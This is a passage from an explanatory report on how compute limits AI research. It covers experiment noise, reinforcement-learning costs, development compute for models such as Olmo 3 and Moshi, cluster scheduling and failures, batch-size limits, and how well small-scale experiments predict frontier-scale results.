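Too few seeds also produce false positives. Suppose none of the nine changes has any effect and the team trains each version once. The best of the nine will still beat the baseline nine times out of ten, because all ten runs are equally likely to score highest. Testing that change at 7 billion parameters then takes about 4,100 chip-hours, more than twice what the team saved by using fewer seeds.

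Some researchers discover how noisy their results are only after drawing conclusions from them. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) initially compared training recipes as though repeating one would give the same score. When the researchers varied the seed, the variation from training was about twice as large as the variation from the limited number of benchmark questions. Using fewer questions saves time but increases the variation from the benchmark. Hugging Face uses only 1,000 questions from most benchmarks in its ablations, which gives a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points for a model that gets half of them right.

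Still, one seed can be a sensible choice for a team looking for big improvements. If the team already knows from earlier work how much results vary between seeds, it can detect a difference of about 0.03 in this example with a single run of each version. It will miss smaller effects, but it can use the chips it saves to test more ideas.

Bundling several changes into one run saves compute but hides their separate effects. If two changes together lower the loss by 0.02, each might contribute half, or one might lower it by 0.03 while the other raises it by 0.01. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026) studies a version of this problem in scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. Researchers often fit these formulas to runs in which size and data grow in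 proportion, which makes their effects nearly impossible to separate. In experiments with models of 5 to 77 million parameters, fits to runs that varied the two more independently made better predictions in 97% of comparisons.

A team can save runs by testing two changes together. It trains one version with neither change, one with only the first, one with only the second, and one with both. With three seeds each, this takes 12 runs, six with each change and six without it. Testing the changes separately with the same precision would take 18. But if the changes interact strongly, the team needs more runs to work out what each does on its own.

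### Why reinforcement-learning experiments cost more

Pre-training processes all the tokens of a text in parallel, but in reinforcement learning the model first has to write its attempts one token at a time. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) measured how this affected the training of Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI with 7 or 32 billion parameters. The reasoning models' attempts averaged over 10,000 tokens, and the longest ran to 32,768. The chips that updated the model spent about 75% of their time waiting for attempts.

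Adding chips solves only part of this problem. At 50 tokens a second, an attempt of 32,768 tokens takes 11 minutes, and running other attempts on extra chips doesn't shorten it. If every update had to wait for one attempt of that length, a thousand updates would take more than a week. The Olmo team reduced the waiting by running generation and training at the same time, but generation remained the bottleneck.

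The experiments also have to run for a long time to be informative. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) compared ways of training an 8-billion-parameter model to solve maths problems. Each initial ablation took 3,500 to 4,000 chip-hours, about as much as a 7-billion run in the example study. Some choices become unstable only in longer runs, so the researchers trained the promising ones further. They then combined the best ones and removed them one at a time, in runs of 16,000 chip-hours. Each of those runs would take more than ten days on 64 chips. The whole project used more than 400,000 chip-hours, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey of the field. That is about as much as the 70-billion pre-training run.

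Researchers also have less theory to guide them than in pre-training. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the models' technical report, the team had to run multiple experiments to find the best settings for each base model. The final reinforcement-learning stage for the first 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about five days, and the team lost at least one of those days to instability. The team later continued its best run for another 21 days on 224 chips.

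### What open developers spent on experiments

Olmo 3 took 8.34 million H100 chip-hours, and Morrison and colleagues attribute 82% of them to development, which includes ablations, searches for good settings and failed runs. They also break the total down by stage, including mid-training, a shorter stage that follows the main pre-training run and uses carefully selected data.

| Stage | Total chip-hours | Final runs | Development share |
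|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 4.07 million | 1.28 million | 68.5% |
| Mid-training and data mixing | 2.48 million | 62,000 | 97.5% |
| Training on example answers | 300,000 | 21,000 | 92.9% |
| Training on preferences between answers | 67,000 | 1,900 | 97.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.41 million | 115,000 | 91.8% |
| All stages | 8.34 million | 1.49 million | 82.2% |

Pre-training used the smallest share of its compute for development because its final runs are so large, but it still used more chip-hours for development than any other stage. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, which focused on pre-training, development took only about half of the compute. Morrison and colleagues attribute the increase to the added stages, each of which needs its own experiments. The 82% excludes 4.9 million hours on AMD chips that the team used to generate training data.

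Development would have kept 1,024 H100s busy for about nine months. *Olmo 3* reports that, on a cluster of that size, 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. At $2 per chip-hour, those 56 days cost $2.75 million, and the full 8.34 million chip-hours would cost about $16.7 million.

A paper's published results can account for only part of the compute a study used. *DeepLoop* (2026), a study of models that pass data through the same layers several times, used about 3,700 chip-hours for its published results and another 7,000 for exploratory experiments left out of the main paper.

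Hugging Face's SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, needed proportionately less compute for experiments. The team ran over 100 ablations. The main run took 276,480 chip-hours including downtime, while ablations, debugging and a restart took 161,280, or 37% of the total. That share assumes 15 days of pre-training ablations, but elsewhere in the guide Hugging Face says they took 20 days, which would raise it to 40%.

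The share is lower partly because SmolLM3's record doesn't cover post-training, where Olmo 3's development share was over 90%. The team also started from a recipe that had worked for its previous model, and the final run was unusually long for such a small model. According to Hugging Face's *SmolLM3*, the final run used 11.2 trillion tokens, or about 3,700 per parameter, while the ablations at the full 3 billion parameters used 100 billion tokens.

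Moshi, a speech model with 7 billion parameters from the French laboratory Kyutai, is at the other extreme. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) uses Kyutai's logs to account for about 3 million chip-hours over nine months. The final runs took less than 4% of those hours. Designing and tuning the model took 71%, failed runs 10%, and debugging 3.9%.

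Another 11% went to ablations and safety analyses, mostly after the final model was finished. These helped check and explain the design for publication but came too late to guide it. A company that publishes little could skip some of them without delaying its next model.

The compute used to develop each part of Moshi also depended heavily on how new that part was. The language model, a fairly standard design, took about 6.5 times as much compute in total as its final training run, while the main speech model took about 40 times as much as its own. Kyutai could use years of published results for the language model but had to work out much of the speech model by experiment, often at full size. If other projects follow the same pattern, a shortage of compute will delay new kinds of model more than improved versions of familiar ones.

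## How does the size of a cluster set the pace of research?

A larger cluster lets a team finish more experiments in a month, but it doesn't always produce a given result sooner. Throughput is the number of experiments finished in a given time, and latency is the time one experiment takes.

### More experiments, or faster ones

In the example study above, training a model with 1 billion parameters took 84 chip-hours, or about 10.5 hours on eight H100s. A cluster of 512 chips can do 64 of these runs at once and finish almost 4,400 in a month. Doubling the cluster doubles that number, as long as the researchers have enough ideas to test, but each run still takes about 10.5 hours.

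Running many experiments at once suits a team with a long list of independent ideas, but it does little for a team that needs each result to design the next experiment. Ten such experiments in a row take 105 hours, more than four days, even if the team has enough chips to run a hundred side by side.

Spare chips can save some time if the team can list the possible results in advance. Suppose each experiment gives a yes or a no, which determines the next experiment. The team can run the first experiment together with both possible successors, which gives two rounds of results in the time of one but takes three runs instead of two. Covering ten rounds at once would take 1,023 runs instead of ten, because the number of possible paths doubles with each round. Even then, a surprising result would lead to an experiment that nobody had prepared.

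Otherwise, the team can only get results sooner by making each run faster, which usually means spreading it over more chips.

### Why extra chips stop shortening a run

In each training step, the model processes a batch of text, and the training software uses the model's errors to adjust the parameters. The next step starts from the adjusted parameters, so the steps have to happen in order. To use more chips, engineers usually enlarge the batch and split it among them. A larger batch gives a better estimate of how to adjust the parameters, so the run needs fewer steps.

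Once the estimate is good enough, adding more text to each step helps very little. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, use an approximation from earlier research in which the progress made in one step is proportional to 1/(1 + *b*₀/*b*). Here *b* is the batch size, and *b*₀ is the size at which returns start to diminish noticeably. If *b*₀ stays constant, it follows that

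steps needed = minimum steps × (1 + *b*₀/*b*)

where the minimum is the number of steps the run would need with an unlimited batch.

The table applies this to a model with 7 billion parameters on H100s at 40% utilisation, assuming a minimum of 10,000 steps and a *b*₀ of 4 million tokens. The batch grows with the number of chips, so every step takes about 1.7 seconds. The table leaves out the time chips spend exchanging data.

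| Chips | Batch (tokens) | Steps | Hours | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 million | 50,000 | 23.0 | 1,470 |
| 128 | 2 million | 30,000 | 13.8 | 1,770 |
| 256 | 4 million | 20,000 | 9.2 | 2,360 |
| 512 | 8 million | 15,000 | 6.9 | 3,540 |
| 1,024 | 16 million | 12,500 | 5.8 | 5,900 |

The first doubling cuts the time by 40% and the last by only 17%. Even with unlimited chips, the run would take 4.6 hours. Speeding up a run this way also reduces throughput, because the run on 1,024 chips uses as many chip-hours as four runs on 64.

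The critical batch size is the batch size beyond which this waste becomes serious. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, defined it as the largest batch with which a run needs at most 20% more text than with the most efficient batch. They trained models of 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters and found that the critical batch size grew with the amount of training text but hardly at all with the size of the model. Their formula gives about 1.2 million tokens for a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens. With ten times the parameters and ten times the text, the critical batch is only about three times as large, so the run needs more than three times as many sequential steps.

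The critical batch size also changes during training. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) took saved copies of two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, from different points in their training. They trained each copy for another 2 billion tokens with several batch sizes, and looked for the largest batch that did not noticeably raise the loss. This size was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly and levelled off at about 17 million tokens. A team can therefore start with small batches and enlarge them later. This trained the smaller model in 43% fewer steps, with a slightly lower final loss.

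The 17 million tokens are more than ten times what the formula from Zhang and colleagues gives for a model of that size. The OLMo models were trained on far more text, which probably explains part of the gap, and the two teams used different tests. An engineer planning a run would be unwise to rely on either figure without measuring.

Engineers can also keep the batch the same size and divide it among more chips. Each chip then has less to calculate, but the chips must still combine their results at every step. In the simplest arrangement, according to Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, each chip receives about two numbers per parameter, however many chips take part. For a model with 7 billion parameters and 16-bit numbers, that is about 28 gigabytes per chip at each step. Suppose this exchange takes 0.2 seconds and the chips can't calculate in the meantime. With a batch of 1 million tokens, going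 from 64 chips to 128 shortens a step from 1.86 seconds to 1.03 (45%), while going from 512 to 1,024 shortens it by only about 25%.

Engineers can also split the model so that different groups of chips hold different layers. But each layer needs the output of the one before it, so the last group is idle until the first text reaches it. To reduce this idle time, the software cuts the batch into pieces and sends them through one after another. With *N* groups and *m* pieces, the chips are idle for a share (*N* − 1)/(*N* − 1 + *m*) of the time. For 16 groups, that is 48% with 16 pieces and about 10% with 128. Newer schedules can eliminate almost all of this idle time, but they also need many pieces, and the critical batch size limits how many pieces are useful.

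Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta (2026), in *SAKURAONE*, measured how much time extra chips save. On a Japanese cluster with 800 H100s, they timed how long a model the size of GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) took to reach a fixed quality in a standard benchmark. It took 105 minutes on 256 chips, 58 on 512 and 42 on 768. Doubling the chips from 256 to 512 cut the time by 45%, slightly less than half, even though each chip processed slightly more text per second in the larger run. The larger run also used a 50% larger batch, and multiplying speed by time suggests that it needed about 19% more text to reach the same quality. The benchmark's organisers have not verified these times.

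### How researchers share a cluster

Few researchers have a cluster to themselves. A program called a scheduler assigns chips to jobs, usually in order of priority, and the remaining jobs wait in a queue. Several organisations have published logs of this process.

*Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) covers March to August 2023 at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which had two clusters with 4,704 A100s (Nvidia's generation before the H100) for developing language models. The laboratory reserved most of its chips for pre-training so that those jobs would not have to wait. Jobs that evaluated models waited the longest, although they were short and needed few chips.

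Meta's research clusters were larger. Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024) analysed 4 million jobs run on 24,000 A100s over 11 months in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*. Each project had a quota of chips, and no job could run for more than seven days. After two hours, a job could lose its chips to one with higher priority, which happened to about 10% of jobs on the larger of the two clusters.

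From December 2024 to March 2025, one team had exclusive use of SAKURAONE while adapting two models with about 70 billion parameters to Japanese medicine. In all three places, small jobs were by far the most common but used little of the chip time.

| Cluster | Small jobs | Large jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Laboratory, newer cluster (2,416 A100s) | Evaluation: 93% of jobs, 0.8% of chip time | Pre-training: 3% of jobs, 94% of chip time |
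| Meta, larger cluster (16,000 A100s) | Less than one server: over 90% of jobs, under 10% of chip time | 256 chips or more: over 66% of chip time |
| SAKURAONE (800 H100s) | Up to 32 chips: 86% of jobs, 5% of chip time | More than 128 chips: 3% of jobs, 73% of chip time |

Delays to small jobs can hold up research more than the jobs' size suggests. Evaluation is often the last stage of an experiment, and until it finishes the researchers can't decide what to try next. On the newer Shanghai cluster, doubling the chip time for evaluation would have taken less than 1% of the total. But evaluation jobs tend to arrive in batches, so a pool of chips just large enough for the average load would still have long queues. The laboratory also found that chips sat idle for nearly half of a typical coding evaluation, while software loaded the model or tested the programs the model had written. By separating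 those stages from the work that needed chips, the laboratory finished sets of evaluations up to 1.8 times as fast.

Jobs can wait in a long queue even when much of the chips' capacity is unused. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (Sheinberg, Gupta and Li, 2026) monitored 319 A100s at a university over ten days in autumn 2024. The median job that needed one chip waited nearly two hours, and the median job that needed several waited two days. Yet on average the cluster used only 29% of its chips' processing capacity. The scheduler gave each job whole chips, and half of the jobs used less than 5% of their chips' capacity on average. Only about a fifth of researchers' time requests were within a factor of two of the actual run time, which makes it hard for a scheduler to plan.

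Chemists and chemical engineers used most of that cluster, so it is a poor guide to a company that trains language models. SAKURAONE is a closer match. Its largest jobs kept their chips busy almost all the time, but its smallest, on one or two servers, left their chips less than 20% busy for at least two-thirds of the allocated time. A research team's shortage of chips may therefore come partly from how it shares them.

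Chips can also be idle because of fragmentation, which means that the free chips are scattered across too many servers. A large job usually needs whole servers with eight chips each. If a hundred servers have one free chip each, a job that needs twelve whole servers can't start, even though a hundred chips are idle. *COMPASS-ABS* (2026), a comparison of schedulers on recorded workloads, describes a 90-minute period in which large jobs needed more than 30 empty servers. With six existing schedulers, only 20 to 30 servers were empty while dozens more were partly full, and jobs stayed blocked throughout. A new scheduler, which moves running jobs to make room, reduced the blocking to about ten minutes. Its developers picked this period to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often such blockages happen.

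### Failures and restarts

When one chip fails in a large training run, the others usually have to stop too, because they need its results at every step. The more chips a run uses, the more often this happens. From the failures on Meta's larger cluster, Kokolis and colleagues projected an interruption every 1.8 hours for a job on 16,384 chips and every 14 minutes for one on 131,072. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) cites Meta's report of a hardware failure about every 2.8 hours when training large models on 16,000 chips, and adds that finding the fault and resuming can take from several hours to days. At the rate projected for 131,072 chips, a run would lose more than a quarter of its time to restarts even if each took only five minutes.

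After a failure, the run resumes from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, and has to repeat everything since then. Frequent saving reduces the repeated work but interrupts training more often. A standard approximation for the best interval is

time between checkpoints = √(2 × time to save × average time between failures)

If saving takes five minutes and failures come every 1.8 hours, the best interval between saves is about 33 minutes. With five-minute restarts, the run would spend about 70% of its time making progress. Cutting the pause for saving to 30 seconds, and saving more often, would raise this to about 86%. The Shanghai laboratory shortened its own pauses by a factor of at least 3.6 by letting training continue while the software wrote the checkpoint to storage.

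A failing job can also disrupt other people's experiments. One job on 1,024 of Meta's chips failed and restarted 35 times, and because it had high priority, it displaced other jobs 548 times. On the larger cluster, such displacements accounted for 16% of the work lost to hardware failures.

Most failed jobs waste very little chip time. About 40% of jobs in the Shanghai log failed, but many of them failed within minutes because of programming errors. On SAKURAONE, failed jobs used only 0.3% of the chip time, while jobs that researchers cancelled used 73.5%. The team gave its runs generous limits and cancelled them once they stopped improving or were clearly going badly. Cancelling a bad run early saves chip time and lets researchers start the next attempt sooner.

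### What the largest clusters can and can't do

Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million and Meta's Superintelligence Labs 1 million. No company could use its whole total for one run, so SpaceX's Colossus 1, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents in one place, is a better guide to the size of a single large cluster.

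At 35% utilisation, Colossus 1 could perform about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in three months, or 40 times the usual estimate of GPT-4's training compute. This is still well below the roughly 10²⁸ FLOP at which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect moving data to seriously slow the chips in a three-month run. A run of that size would need about 3.7 million H100s, more than twice OpenAI's total. The 10²⁸ estimate is theoretical and makes several optimistic assumptions, so real runs may slow down at a smaller scale. Faster networks or methods that work with larger batches would raise the limit.

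Smaller runs reach their maximum speed on far fewer chips. The example study's 70-billion-parameter run takes 413,000 chip-hours, so 300,000 H100s would finish it in less than an hour and a half if they could divide the work perfectly. But if its critical batch size is 17 million tokens, as in the OLMo models, its 1.4 trillion tokens take about 83,000 steps. If each step takes at least a second, the run lasts at least 23 hours, and about 18,000 chips are enough to finish it in that time. The whole cluster could train 16 such models at once in a day, but it couldn't finish any one of them sooner.

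## Can small experiments stand in for large ones?

If small experiments reliably predict the results of large ones, a company can test hundreds of ideas for the cost of one full-size run. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, express this as a ratio:

near-frontier experiments = *x* × (experimental compute ÷ compute of the training run)

A near-frontier experiment is one whose result holds for the largest models, and *x* measures how far researchers can extrapolate upwards. It is 1 if only full-size tests are reliable, and 1,000 if tests at a thousandth of full size are reliable.

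Denain and Wu estimate that in 2024 OpenAI spent about nine times as much on the rest of its R&D compute as on final training runs. That would pay for at most nine full-size experiments, or 9,000 if *x* is 1,000. Whitfill and Wu assume that experimental compute is only a third of training compute, because OpenAI reportedly spent a third as much on research as on training. Their ratio is probably too low, since much of the "training" money seems to have paid for runs that never became products.

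Better algorithms don't raise the ratio of experiment size to training-run size, because they make experiments and the training run more efficient by the same factor. The ratio falls when training runs grow faster than experimental compute. If the largest run quadruples in a year and a team's experiments stay the same size, an experiment that was a thousandth the size of the largest run becomes a four-thousandth. Whitfill and Wu get opposite answers when they estimate whether researchers can replace compute, depending on whether they count chips or near-frontier experiments.

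### Predicting a large run from small ones

To forecast a large run, researchers train a series of small models, fit a scaling law to the results and extend the curve. A common form is

loss = irreducible loss + *A* × *C*^(−α)

where *C* is training compute, and *A* and α come from the fit. The irreducible loss is what remains even for a perfect model, because text is partly unpredictable. The rest is the excess loss.

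Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, fitted this formula to two designs. LSTMs, the leading language models before 2017, read one token at a time and carry a running memory. Transformers, the basis of nearly all current models, can look back directly at any earlier token. The models had fewer than 30 million parameters, so the largest runs took roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. With an irreducible loss of 1.9, the fits were:

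- early transformer: excess loss = 74.9 × *C*^(−0.089)
- LSTM: excess loss = 39.7 × *C*^(−0.067)

Each tenfold increase in compute therefore cuts the transformer's excess loss by 19% and the LSTM's by 14%. The table follows from these formulas.

| Training compute | Transformer's excess loss | LSTM's excess loss | Compute an LSTM needs to match the transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ FLOP | 2.82 | 3.36 | 14 times as much |
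| 10¹⁷ FLOP | 2.30 | 2.88 | 29 times as much |
| 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | 0.81 | 1.31 | 1,400 times as much |

The last row, which corresponds to a notable model of 2023, uses about 65,000 times as much compute as the largest experiment. If the LSTM's true exponent were 0.0725 or 0.0615 instead of 0.067, with the same loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP, its predicted excess loss in that row would change by only 8%, to 1.21 or 1.42. But the 1,400 would become 280 or 9,400, because loss falls so slowly with compute that a small error in loss corresponds to a large error in compute.

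The statistical error of the fit is much smaller than this. The 95% interval for the LSTM's exponent is ±0.001, which gives a range of about 1,000 to 1,900. Gundlach and colleagues expect larger errors from imperfect tuning, the assumed irreducible loss and the choice of data. This uncertainty doesn't matter to a team that only has to choose between the two designs, because the transformer is better at either extreme.

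Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI made a more expensive error in 2020, when they used scaling laws to work out how to divide compute between a larger model and more training text. For 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their formulas give 50 billion parameters and 43 billion tokens, less than one token per parameter. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion, which led to the rule of about 20 tokens per parameter. Under that rule, the same compute would train a model with 10 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens. Later researchers traced the mistake partly to the small size of Kaplan's models.

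According to a formula from Gundlach and colleagues, the Kaplan recipe for splitting compute between model size and training data needs only about 1% more compute than the best split at 10¹⁹ FLOP, but 3.7 times as much at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. A team that tested the recipe only at the smaller scale could have found nothing wrong.

A forecast also depends on the range of tokens per parameter in the small runs. Kricheli and colleagues found that more varied runs give better predictions. In one example, the less varied runs implied that a thousandfold increase in compute called for a model 12 times larger, while the more varied runs implied one 110 times larger. Neither answer is necessarily right, because the second fit put the irreducible loss at an implausible zero. Of 24 published sets of runs, 13 failed their test for sufficient variety, though they consider fits to such sets imprecise, not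 useless. They suggest using two widely separated ratios, such as 20 and 400 tokens per parameter. The benefit is unproven for large models. In ten public collections of training results, the more varied sets gave better predictions in only about half of the comparisons.

### Settings that transfer across sizes

A large model also needs suitable settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. The best learning rate for a small model can make a large model's training unstable, and searching for a better rate at full size would mean repeating the most expensive run.

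In 2021 Yang and colleagues published μTransfer, a method that rescales each layer's starting values and learning rate according to its width. With a common optimizer (the rule that turns a model's errors into updates), a hidden layer four times as wide gets a quarter of the learning rate. According to *Towards a Principled Muon under μP* (2026), the best setting for a narrow model then also suits a wide one, so the search doesn't have to be repeated. Another approach is to find the best settings at several small sizes and fit a curve to them. Gundlach and colleagues tried eight learning rates at each of 11 widths, training each trial model on 5% of the usual text, so the search at each width used less than half the compute of a full run.

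A badly tuned baseline can make almost any new idea look good. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared the standard optimizer, AdamW, with ten alternatives, some of which were reported to double the speed of training. But in a widely used recipe for a model with 100 million parameters, adjusting AdamW's learning rate alone also doubled the speed. When all the optimizers were well tuned, the best alternatives were up to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at 100 million parameters but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. A team that relied on the smaller test would expect to save 29% of its compute on the larger model but would save only about 9%.

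Wen and colleagues also found that optimizer rankings could change late in a run, as the learning rate falls, so stopping tests early to save compute is risky. Another team had ranked the optimizers differently, probably because it used much smaller batches, which suit a handful of chips. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) disputes the shrinking advantage, arguing that the gains persist in larger models if researchers transfer the settings properly.

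### How little compute past innovations took

The best evidence for relying on small experiments comes from *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025). Barnett catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used to develop each one from the paper that introduced it. The last column of the table converts some of his estimates into H100 time at 40% utilisation.

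| Innovation | Year | FLOP | H100 chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 28 |
| FlashAttention (faster code for part of the transformer) | 2022 | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 440 |
| Grouped-query attention (smaller key-value caches) | 2023 | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 1,300 |
| Multi-head latent attention (compressed caches) | 2024 | 1.6 × 10²³ | 110,000 |
| Multi-token prediction (training a model to predict several tokens at once) | 2024 | 3.9 × 10²³ | 270,000 |

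Barnett asked how many of the innovations researchers could have developed under a cap on compute. They could have developed about half with no more compute than was used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and also about half with no more than eight H100s. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

Most of the surviving innovations are older, however. Seven of the eight innovations from 2024 required more than 6 × 10²² FLOP, at least 1,600 times as much as the transformer. Excluding innovations that needed almost no computation, the compute required grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% interval: 1.9 to 3.4). If that continues, the median requirement will reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028, and even a cap far above GPT-2's level could then slow progress.

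But even 3.4-fold growth is slower than that of the largest training runs, which have grown at least fourfold a year. If experiments grow 2.5-fold a year and the largest runs grow fourfold, experiments become ten times smaller relative to the largest run every five years. Researchers would then be extrapolating further than they used to, which is what a rising *x* means.

Barnett's figures also leave out failed ideas and unpublished trials. They cover the first paper on an innovation but not later work that tested it at larger scales, so they are better evidence of how much compute it takes to discover an idea than of how much it takes to show that the idea is reliable enough for a final training run. However, some of the original researchers could have managed with less compute than they used.

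### Gains that grow with scale

Barnett's count gives every innovation equal weight. If a few innovations account for most of the progress, what matters is whether small experiments could have identified those few.

Gundlach and colleagues first ran ablations on a small transformer to measure how much compute each component, such as the optimizer or the method for encoding word order, saved in reaching a fixed loss. Most changes saved less than half the compute. Together, all the improvements they tested made a transformer 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, although multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times. Including published estimates for better data, tokenizers and another design change brings the total gain to about 76-fold. Yet Ho and colleagues had earlier analyzed hundreds of models and estimated that algorithmic efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

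Most of the missing gain appears when the researchers extrapolate to 2023 levels of compute. They estimate a factor of 352 from replacing LSTMs with transformers that followed the Kaplan recipe, 3.7 from the Chinchilla correction and 2.6 from everything else. Multiplied together, these give a gain of about 3,360, or 11.7 doublings, 88% of which come from the first two changes, both of which depend on scale. For a model trained with only 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might be about 20-fold. When the researchers varied the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25%, holding the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860, and the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of it.

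The estimate may even understate the role of scale. It uses a constant twofold gain for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an analysis by the research organisation Forethought, cites two studies in which this gain grows with compute. One estimates a sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰, so the size of the effect is still very uncertain.

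Gundlach and colleagues' own method complicates the case against small experiments. Their final experiments took three days on eight V100s, chips two generations older than the H100, and they used the results to predict training runs that take tens of thousands of times as much compute. The 88% figure depends on such extrapolation being reliable. If it is, a series of small runs can show that an innovation improves with scale, even though a test at one size can't. The whole series would take only a third more compute than its largest run if each run used a quarter of the compute of the next larger one.

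The transformer's advantage was easy to see at small scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP it already matched an LSTM that had used 14 times as much compute, and the original paper needed the equivalent of only 28 H100 chip-hours. A small test would have badly underestimated the benefit at large scale, but researchers would still have chosen the transformer. Small tests would mislead them about a change that has no effect on small models, or even harms them, but helps large ones. Gundlach and colleagues think such changes may exist, but nobody knows how many, because researchers who test only small models would discard them.

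*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley et al., 2025) makes a similar distinction between innovations that help at every size and those that need a lot of compute. On a model with 165 million parameters, three innovations of the first kind together gave a 3.5-fold gain. Multi-query attention, which is of the second kind, gave no gain during training. Team member Henry Josephson explains in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) that it saves memory, which mattered little in the small models of 2019 but a great deal in later ones. The team tested at only one size and relied partly on published work to classify the innovations, so this is weaker evidence than runs at several sizes would be.

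Josephson also reports an objection from the researcher Tom Davidson. Frontier runs now use so much compute that fewer are possible, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed, which suggests that researchers extrapolate successfully from smaller runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use hundreds of H100s, enough to reveal many effects that outsiders can't see. Both can be right, since an experiment can be large by academic standards and still be a thousandth the size of the company's next model.

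### What a team can test at small scale

The simplest case is code that produces the same mathematical result faster. A team can check that the result is correct on a tiny model, but measuring the speed may take many chips. Nine of Barnett's 36 innovations needed almost no computation in total, but one of those nine, a way of dividing training among chips, needed hardware with the peak speed of nearly 500 H100s. Such a test occupies a large cluster only briefly, but a team without access to one can't run it.

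Changes to a transformer's standard components, such as its activation functions and normalisation, also seem to carry over fairly well from small experiments to large ones. Gundlach and colleagues compared a modern transformer with one that lacked four improvements made since 2017, and the two had similar scaling exponents, 0.093 and 0.089. But by their formulas, the modern version's advantage would grow from about 8% at 10¹⁶ FLOP to twofold at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, so small experiments give only an approximate measure of the advantage at larger scales.

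Choices about training data are riskier to test at small scale. Developers often filter web text and keep only the part they judge best. A strict filter can suit a small model, which trains on little text, but a large model would have to train on the same pages repeatedly. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) found that the best share to keep grew in proportion to *C*^0.25 for one collection of web text and *C*^0.14 for another, where *C* is training compute. For the first collection, the forecast was that keeping the top 30% would be best at 10²³ FLOP. At a thousandth of that compute, the same rule gives about 5%, so a team that copied the setting from its small test would discard more than four-fifths of the text it should have kept. A series of runs at different sizes would have revealed the trend.

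*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that low-quality text hurt models trained with little compute but helped large models trained for long enough. With enough compute, it may be best not to filter the training data at all. At least where good text is scarce, a change that looks harmful in a small test can help at scale.

Reinforcement learning is probably the hardest to test at small scale, because a model can learn only from problems it sometimes solves. Suppose it makes 16 attempts at each problem. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, the model solves about 81% of the problems at least once. If the chance is 0.1%, it solves fewer than 2%, and the training procedure has almost nothing to reward. A team can give a small model easier problems, but a method that works on those may not work on harder ones.

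Forethought adds that small models stop improving at a much lower level than large ones, but it calls the evidence that reinforcement learning depends on scale suggestive, not conclusive. It knows of no study that cleanly measures how the compute saved by reinforcement learning changes with scale, as Gundlach and colleagues did for the transformer. Researchers also want to know whether the training improves performance on unfamiliar tasks, but they have no agreed way to measure this. Shortening the runs instead of shrinking the model is risky, because some choices that look stable at first fail later. For reinforcement learning, *x* may therefore be far below 1,000.

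## Can more or better researchers make up for scarce compute?

A company that can't get more chips can still hire more researchers, or use AI to do some of their work. The extra labour can help it check code before it runs, stop hopeless experiments early and choose experiments more carefully. But researchers still need compute to train a model and find out whether a promising idea works.

### The production function

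Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a production function, a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. The usual choice for AI research has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

research effort = [γ × *K*^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × *L*^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here *K* is experimental compute and *L* is research labour, both measured relative to today, so today's research effort is 1. γ is the weight on compute, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. At σ = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so economists use the value it approaches, *K*^γ × *L*^(1−γ).

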